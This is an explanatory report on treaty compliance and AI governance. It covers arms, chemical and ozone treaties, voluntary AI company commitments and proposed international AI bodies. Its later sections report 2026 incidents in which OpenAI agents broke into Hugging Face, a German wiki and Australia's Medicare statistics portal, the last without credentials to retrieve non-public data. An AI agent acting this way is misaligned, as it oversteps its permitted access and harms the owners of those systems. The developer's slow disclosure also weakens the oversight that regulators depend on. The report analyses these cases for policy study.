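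A treaty can deter an action even if it sets no penalty, because breaking a promise can provoke a stronger reaction than the action alone would. According to one argument, if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in place, the United States would have responded with a limited military or political move, but building one after the two countries banned such systems in 1972 would have damaged their relationship as a whole.

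Chayes and Chayes also warn that a treaty can fail even when its members comply with it. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### The reply: easy promises are easy to keep

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply with treaties, but argue that they may do so because the treaties ask little of them. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals play no more wrong notes at concerts than the others, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that those orchestras switched to easier music.

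Downs and colleagues focus on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many famous treaties look shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet missile launchers at roughly their existing number. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

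When agreements became deeper, their enforcement usually became stronger too. Under the early world trade rules, an accused country could block a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much larger trade concessions in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation nearly automatic.

The nuclear and conventional arms treaties of the late Cold War fit the argument of Downs and colleagues least well, because they made deep cuts with no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows what it would have done without the treaties. That is a fair point, but the treaties also had intrusive inspections, and each side could resume building if it caught the other cheating.

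### When does cheating stop paying?

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to stop building a certain weapon. The numbers are each state's yearly benefits.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each. They would have got 3 each if both had complied.

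If cheating is detected with probability *p* and punished with a penalty *F*, a state that cheats on a compliant rival gains 2 but expects to lose *p* × *F*. Cheating brings no net gain once *p* × *F* reaches 2. In an undemanding agreement, where cheating gains only 0.2, a tenth of the penalty is enough at the same chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if cheating gains 2 | Penalty needed if cheating gains 0.2 |
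|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |

A shallow agreement can survive without any formal penalty because a little embarrassment might lower a government's payoff by 0.2. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, so neither works alone. Even perfect monitoring deters nobody if no penalty follows, which may help explain why Hoffman's team found no benefit from transparency and oversight by themselves.

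Rivals can enforce an agreement themselves, without a court, provided that each can see what the other is doing. If B catches A cheating and stops complying as well, A gets 1 a year instead of 3. When B is certain to notice, one year of this cancels A's gain. When B has only a 10% chance of noticing, it would have to retaliate for ten years, and longer in practice, because governments care less about distant losses.

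Downs and colleagues ran a fuller version for two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period trade war was enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but as in the table, deeper promises need heavier penalties.

Chayes and Chayes point out that early discovery can remove the gain from cheating, because the rival responds before the cheater has benefited. In that case, monitoring works without any added penalty. It does not help when cheating brings an immediate benefit or when nobody is prepared to respond.

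From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could watch, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors in port could see whether a tanker had these tanks, and port authorities could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive.

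Both camps cite this case as support, with some justification. The new rule made cheating visible, as Chayes and Chayes would advise, and let ports impose a serious penalty. The EU has had a similar experience with its member states. Governments break EU rules both because they gain from doing so and because they lack the capacity to comply, and helping them comply works better when backed by a credible penalty.

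### Why governments still choose soft law

Governments often leave penalties out of international agreements, even if penalties help. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard explanation in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They judge an agreement by whether it is legally binding, how precise it is, and whether it gives a third party the authority to interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong on all three, and an agreement is soft to the degree that it is weak on any of them.

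Hard law makes a state's promises more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts the state's freedom more, especially when an outside body can rule against the state. Soft law lets governments begin before they understand a problem well, learn from experience, and compromise with states that want different things. It may be the best choice available for a new problem with uncertain consequences, and Abbott and Snidal do not regard it as failed hard law.

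*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* found that, between 1976 and 2020, states took longer to ratify disarmament treaties with strong obligations. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave penalties out on purpose and rely on informal pressure, so their absence doesn't make an agreement meaningless. However, it is difficult for an outsider to tell such an agreement from one that nobody meant to enforce.

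### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, so a state that suspects a breach can do little more than ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The treaty required little of the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty but expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

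In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1992.

Since 1987 members have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many states do not submit them and nobody has a mandate to check them. Self-reporting has similar problems in public health. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that experts routinely question governments' scores of their own outbreak readiness because the scores are easy to manipulate. Outside reviews exist, but they are voluntary.

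The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and factories, and OPCW inspectors visit them and watch the weapons being destroyed. The United States eliminated the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed to more than 72,000 tonnes.

The OPCW has had more trouble with what states do not declare. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after the attacks. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

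Inspections don't fully explain why the chemical weapons treaty worked better than the biological one. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut their chemical arsenals in 1990, before the chemical treaty existed. Biological weapons work is also harder to inspect, because a tank that grows vaccine can grow anthrax, and a small sample is enough to restart production. The United States raised this as one of its objections in 2001, when it rejected a draft inspection system for the biological treaty. Still, the chemical treaty gave other governments evidence they could act on, while a huge breach of the biological treaty went on for almost twenty years with no official finding against it.

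### The ozone layer and dirty money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a successful environmental treaty. Countries have phased out about 98% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Downs and colleagues were unimpressed by its early results because most of the first cuts came before ratification and studies suggested that polluters would have made them anyway. But governments later strengthened the treaty from a partial cut to a full phase-out, and by then it had several measures to support compliance. Members report their production and use every year, a fund pays poorer countries' extra costs, and members may not trade the chemicals with non-members.

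The ozone treaty's trade ban is unusual. Follow-up procedures in environmental agreements generally exclude sanctions, according to the Stimson Center's *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* (2025). Cheaper substitutes also made the ozone treaty easier to comply with, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from its rules.

Even here, national reports were not enough to reveal a breach. Governments learned of it from scientists outside the reporting system who were measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 these scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

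The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding, but they are precise. For example, banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Officials from other countries review each member's laws, visit to interview regulators and banks, and publish grades. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the FATF is soft on legal obligation but fairly hard on precision and outside judgement. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, is binding but has almost no one to apply it.

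The FATF can put countries that do badly on a public list. It named 15 countries and territories in 2000 and eight more in 2001, and by late 2006 it had removed all of them after they changed their laws or practices. No government has to impose the penalty, which comes largely from foreign banks that ask more questions of customers in a listed country or stop dealing with them. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, which is a heavier penalty than many treaties provide.

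It is less clear whether the new laws reduced money laundering. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, in over 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for the identification that the FATF's standards require. Firms in tax havens, which had been under the most pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in the United States and the United Kingdom, two countries that help write the standards and have never been on the list.

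## What has become of AI commitments that no outside body monitors?

AI companies have made voluntary promises to governments since 2023, and researchers with no official mandate have tried to find out whether the companies kept them. The researchers found public evidence for about half of what companies promised the White House, and much less for costly promises such as protecting models from theft. Some promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company kept them. Reporting of incidents is weaker still. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026, the company took almost three months to tell the government, and no rule clearly required it to report sooner.

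### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their own models (attacking them to find flaws), protecting the weights of unreleased models, sharing information about risks, and developing ways to label AI-generated images and sound. The White House set up no way to monitor the results.

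In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the monitoring themselves. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the original text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

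The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no image or audio models and automatically got full marks. The other half averaged 83.9%, still higher than for any other commitment.

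Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%. Companies also did badly on sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for this, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

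All 16 companies reported what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company has to describe a model to sell it. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that states, too, mostly keep the promises that require little of them.

The study can't show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because that would require knowing what the same companies would have done without them. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed two months later, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

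### When does a low score mean a broken promise?

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which the companies had mostly not promised to publish. A company might protect its weights well without explaining how, since a detailed description of its security would help someone trying to steal them. So the 17% could reflect poor security, secrecy or both.

Vague wording is another problem because it makes compliance hard to score. The companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without saying how much power is enough. They also promised to protect children. Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children. Another scorer could reasonably have given Meta a zero. Wang and colleagues awarded points for any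 constructive step, even where a company's other conduct contradicted it, and came to doubt whether such general commitments mean much.

The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. Read literally, this meant that a company that never overtook its rivals had promised almost nothing. In September, when the White House announced the second group of signatories, it changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

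An inspector with access to a company's building and computer systems could establish fairly quickly whether it restricts who can copy its model weights. But no amount of access would settle whether the company has done enough to "advance privacy", because the people who wrote that promise never decided what would count.

### How governments score on their own pledges

Governments seem to do better. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has assessed 22 of the G7's priority pledges on digital technology, AI and quantum computing. The group's *G7 France* reports average compliance of 74%, just below the 78% average for G7 pledges on all subjects. Pledges from 2024 scored 94%, and six from 2025 had reached 83% by December 2025.

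These scores cover all technology pledges, most of which concern AI. Scott's *G7 France* reports that AI accounted for over 85% of the G7's 33 technology pledges in 2024 and just over 67% of 70 in 2025. The researchers chose only six of those 70 pledges to assess, so the 83% is based on a small, selected sample.

The scale is also generous. The group scores each government from −1 to +1, with 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and converts the result to a percentage. A government that has started work on every commitment but completed none would therefore score 50%.

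van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report*, tracked 20 pledges on all subjects over the six months after the 2025 summit. The lowest mark, 31%, went to a pledge to develop a roadmap for a market in critical minerals, as the G7 Research Group reports. That is one of the easier promises to check, because the roadmap either exists or doesn't. One pledge proves little, but it is a reminder that a high score can come from a soft promise as well as from a diligent government.

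### Did companies publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, a promise that, unusually, anyone could check. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the independent evaluator METR, includes at least 11 developers that have published one. Ten of them are among the 16 original signatories in AGORA's archive. The number of signatories later grew to 20, so a little over half appear to have kept their promise.

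All 11 companies seem to have published at least a draft by the time the Paris summit closed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the ten days before the summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. xAI released only a draft, which it planned to update within three months. It missed that date, and observers noticed at once because xAI had named it.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to resolve. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document, a short model card, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had called the first release experimental, and the Seoul text doesn't specify whether an experimental release counts or how soon a safety report must follow. The parliamentarians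 had a fair complaint about transparency, since people were using the model before Google published the model card, but it is difficult to show that Google broke the commitments as written.

Publishing a framework also demands little of a company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most regular attempt to judge what companies actually do. Its reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American school scale. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The table shows the July 2026 grades overall and for three of the six subjects. "Existential safety" concerns whether a company is prepared to keep control of systems far more capable than today's.

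| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- | F |
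| Mistral | Yes | F | F | D- | F |

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, four companies' overall grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen.

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor predictor of these grades. Z.ai, which signed, has the same grade for safety frameworks as Alibaba, which did not. Mistral signed but got an F, the same grade as DeepSeek, a non-signatory. The Future of Life Institute finds it odd that Mistral, Europe's top AI company, came last even though the EU leads on AI safety regulation.

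The grades measure companies against the reviewers' idea of good practice, so a low grade isn't evidence of a broken promise. But the reviewers did conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

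Anthropic's pledge to pause came before the Seoul commitments. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. One reason Anthropic gave was that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. In a blog post quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), it also argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less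 safe". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The new policy replaces the old commitment with others, including a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, a process for outside review and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. A board member described the change as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and three more versions had taken effect by the end of May.

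Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious. A company that pauses while its competitors continue is like a state that keeps an arms agreement while its rival cheats, and a unilateral promise does not change what competitors do. But the old promise was only going to matter when it was hard to keep. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and outsiders cannot rely much on a pledge that lapses under competitive pressure.

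Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and some conclude that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. But Anthropic published the change and its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. It is debatable whether the new policy still satisfies the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high, and nobody has the authority to rule on it.

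### From pledges to laws

The pledges have been more successful as a starting point for regulation. Before 2023 no developer had published a policy on when a model would be too dangerous to release, and at least 11 now have. Companies, testers and officials discuss these policies in roughly the same terms, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and risk reports, which makes it possible to compare companies. GovAI argues that the policies served as a foundation for several laws, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

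That claim is most convincing for California, whose law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It is less convincing for the EU, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges. The frameworks could have influenced only the rules for general-purpose models, which came later.

A law also fixes the main weakness of a pledge, which is that the company can drop it. Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause, but California law still requires it to publish a framework. However, lawmakers who start from the companies' own frameworks may copy their gaps. California lets each developer define its own thresholds, much as the Seoul commitments did.

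The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which the UN's scientific panel later analysed, was an early test of the new laws. OpenAI had been testing the maximum hacking ability of a group of models, including an unreleased prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after the threat had been contained and someone had alerted the FBI.

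When an AI broke out of its developer's control and into another company, California officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

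The public heard about the intrusion at Hugging Face within weeks, partly because the victim was a technology company that could detect it and had good reason to disclose it. Victims less able to detect an intrusion may never learn of it. Nolan (2026) reported in September that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

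### The Medicare breach

An Australian case is the best documented, because a senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents.

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

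| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
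| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator | 144 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 days, until it found it in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then knew for at least another 29 days before telling Australia. The news took nine more days to get from an inbox at Services Australia to the top of the government.

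OpenAI had sent its email at 2.42am to an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", which was true but played down the fact that its own model had exploited it. The company did state that a model had done this, and offered a briefing and evidence. It also wrote that it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

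The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that the government was by then looking at three other systems that the agents might have compromised. Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

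OpenAI apologised and, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), accepted that it should have handled its response better and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. At a parliamentary hearing in October, it admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

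The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though it said the company was constructive afterwards. It also faulted the government, which had designed its procedures for malicious hackers. Officials were unsure whether an AI agent that gained access while doing research was something new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

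### Which rules required OpenAI to report it?

OpenAI probably had no obligation to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion. Australia's data-breach law covers personal information and requires the organisation that held it to report a breach. OpenAI was the intruder rather than the holder, and it had found no sign that its agent took any personal information. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI enters a system without permission. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

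California's law was unlikely to help, since the more serious Hugging Face breach had not met its threshold. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but a minor intrusion in Australia by an internal model might not qualify, and the report would go to European authorities. None of the international texts then in force covered the intrusion. The Seoul commitments direct companies to their home governments, which in OpenAI's case is the US government.

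Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) points out that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out. Britain is in a similar position. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's approach.

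Australia plans to close its own gap with legislation due in 2027. The new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The word "rapidly" could cause the same trouble as the White House commitments, since a company that had just reviewed billions of runs could argue that 29 days was rapid. PM&C recommended that the government consider "time-bound" reporting, and a deadline in hours or days would leave much less room for dispute.

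### What would an international reporting duty have changed?

If an international agreement had required developers to tell the affected country about any unauthorised access by their models within 72 hours of learning of it, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The developer knew about the access by 12 August at the latest. Services Australia could have closed the hole in its portal that much sooner, leaving less time for someone with worse intentions to find it.

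The duty would also have specified where to send reports. If every country had named an office to receive them, OpenAI's message would have gone to people whose job was to recognise it, and the prime minister's office might have known within a day or two. If the agreement had also required countries to pool their reports, officials in Canberra could have seen the Hugging Face and German cases alongside their own and worried less about whether theirs was a one-off.

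All of this depends on how the agreement defines an incident. A threshold like California's would have excluded the breach. So would a rule that covered only released models, because the agent was internal. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A broad definition could bring officials more trivial reports than they can handle, but the Medicare case suggests that a narrow one would miss early warnings.

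The reporting duty would not have prevented the breach or shortened the first 54 days of the delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Shortening that period would take either a separate duty to monitor agents while they work and keep the records, or an outsider with enough access to check. If each discovery brought a penalty, a strict reporting rule could even discourage a company from voluntarily searching its old logs, as OpenAI did. To address this, GovAI proposes trying out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.

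A report also would not have let Australia check whether OpenAI's account was complete. Services Australia examined its own server, but only OpenAI had the record of what the agent was trying to do and where else it had been.

An agreement between states would also bind OpenAI only if the United States joined it and required its companies to comply. Australia has some leverage without such an agreement because OpenAI wants to do business there, and Altman had to listen when its prime minister complained. A poorer country with a smaller market would have more to gain from an international rule. If the agent had entered that country's health ministry website instead, there might have been nobody checking the inbox.

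## Which bodies have been proposed to gather evidence, set standards and certify?

Researchers, companies and UN officials have proposed dozens of international bodies for AI. Many of these bodies would review the science, help governments agree on rules, certify national regulators or pass on warnings. They would have no inspectors and no power to stop a developer, so states would have to do the inspection and enforcement. Under the most detailed proposal, an international body would certify countries rather than companies, and certified countries would close their markets to AI from uncertified ones. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, a leading AI scientist and the heads of three AI companies asked for parts of such a system, mostly shared tests and incident reports.

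### Two maps of the proposals

*International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models by what the body would do. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe four idealised bodies. Their group included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio. The table matches the four bodies to the seven models.

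| Model in the review | What the body does | Existing example | Closest match in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific consensus** | Gives governments a shared account of the research | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
| **Political norm-setting** | Helps governments agree on principles | G7, G20, OECD | None |
| **Coordination of rules** | Sets common standards and helps states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
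| **Enforcement** | Restricts a dangerous technology and checks compliance | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
| **Emergency response** | Warns of emergencies and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board | None |
| **Joint research** | Pools scientists and equipment | CERN | AI Safety Project |
| **Sharing of benefits** | Gives more countries access to the technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

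Bodies that build scientific consensus, set political norms, coordinate rules or respond to emergencies mostly leave it to national governments to deal with developers. A body that shares the benefits of AI could support oversight indirectly, though it would not oversee anyone itself. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to its models as a reward to countries that accept stricter regulation.

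According to the review, however, governments now often prefer to extend an existing organisation or norm rather than found a new institution. Some of these functions may therefore end up with the OECD or a UN agency.

### Panels and forums

A scientific body is the easiest of these to set up, because its experts only publish reports, which nobody has to act on. The idea is older than the UN's scientific panel. In 2018 France and Canada envisaged an Intergovernmental Panel on AI similar to the IPCC, but the project became the Global Partnership on AI. The review describes a plan by Kemp and colleagues for a full assessment every three years, with quick studies of special issues in between.

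Mulgan and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory, which would be closer to an oversight tool. It would publish an annual report and keep a registry of crucial AI systems and a database of incidents in a standard format. An official in Canberra could have used such a database to check whether other countries had seen agents behave like the one that entered the Medicare portal. But if the observatory could not demand reports, it would have to rely on companies and governments to send them.

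Panels on AI also have less evidence to draw on than the IPCC does. Ho and colleagues note that the IPCC's most recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. There is much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and companies hold a lot of the relevant data. Roberts, another critic in the review, points out that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC.

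Ho and colleagues doubt that a panel with members from every region could reach a scientific consensus on such a new and disputed subject. They suggest that smaller, less official panels might keep up with the field better. Governments now have both a broadly representative UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, which is closer to the smaller kind.

A norm-setting body is made up of ministers or officials rather than scientists. It issues principles, and each government decides whether to follow them. Most proposals assign this role to an existing group such as the G20, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose a new International AI Organisation, hosted by a neutral country, which would begin with non-binding rules.

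A small forum of this kind can agree on more than a large one, but it may exclude a country whose cooperation it needs. The review mentions China as the controversial case.

Small groups sometimes start something bigger. The review cites the Lysøen Declaration of 1998, in which Canada and Norway began a network that grew to 11 states. It credits the network with influencing the treaty banning landmines and the founding of the International Criminal Court. This overstates the network's influence on the landmine treaty, which states had already signed in December 1997. Norway took a similar route in 2026, when it launched the Call for Control with Finland.

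### Common standards

Ho and colleagues propose a coordinating body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would write standards for governments to put into their own laws, help countries that lack expertise, and perhaps monitor whether countries comply. The mildest form of monitoring would be self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could also audit each country's rules and enforcement. The most intrusive form would be searching for large data centres and inspecting them. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

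Speed is a problem for any such body, because international standards usually take years to write. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose that governments regulate models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and that the saving comes entirely from better algorithms. Two years later, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁴-operation model with 10²³ operations and avoid regulation. If a standards body took four years to revise the threshold, developers could by then do the same with 10²² operations.

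Von Ingersleben, whom the review cites, found that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards. Their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The two countries may therefore agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability sooner than they agree on what level is too high.

One body the review puts in this group would be far more powerful than the others. Chowdhury wants a global body for generative AI that receives unconditional funding from AI companies and makes decisions that bind them. It could require changes to a model's design or even halt its use. Governments would presumably have to give it that authority in their own laws, because a company has no reason to obey an international body without its home state's backing.

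### Warnings and emergencies

Proposals for AI borrow from international arrangements for health emergencies, nuclear accidents and finance. The World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern, and a 1986 convention under the IAEA provides for early notification of nuclear accidents. Bremmer and Suleyman propose a Geotechnology Stability Board to coordinate national regulators and standards bodies. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and supervisors. Gutierrez proposes that an international institution issue alerts like Interpol's red notices, and that developers be able to contest an alert before an arbitration board.

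Suppose hospitals in South Korea discover that criminals are using a newly released model to destroy their backups. The country's contact office sends the technical details to the board. The board's staff judge whether hospitals elsewhere are at risk and alert other governments within hours. Those governments tell their own hospitals to fix the vulnerability, and cloud companies close the attackers' accounts. The board only passes on a warning, but without it each country might have to discover the attack for itself.

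An emergency board probably requires less of states than the other bodies do, since even rivals want to know about an attack that could reach them next. The United States and China have already agreed on a bilateral channel of this kind. The board's main limitation is that it acts after a dangerous system is in use.

### How certifying a country would work

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write standards and also certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would cover civilian AI, which the paper defines as all AI except what states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

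They chose to certify countries mainly to protect secrets. A body that examined OpenAI or DeepSeek directly would learn how they build their models, and its staff could leak this knowledge or lose it to hackers. If the American regulator oversees American companies and the IAIO oversees the regulator, most of the technical detail never leaves the country. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, with advice from regulators, companies and researchers.
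2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of applying them.
3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks the law, and also whether the regulator is capable of enforcing it. The FATF, the task force on money laundering, does something similar when it grades countries on 11 practical outcomes.
4. A state that passes receives a certificate.
5. Certified states ban imports of AI products from uncertified ones, including goods that have such AI anywhere in their supply chain.
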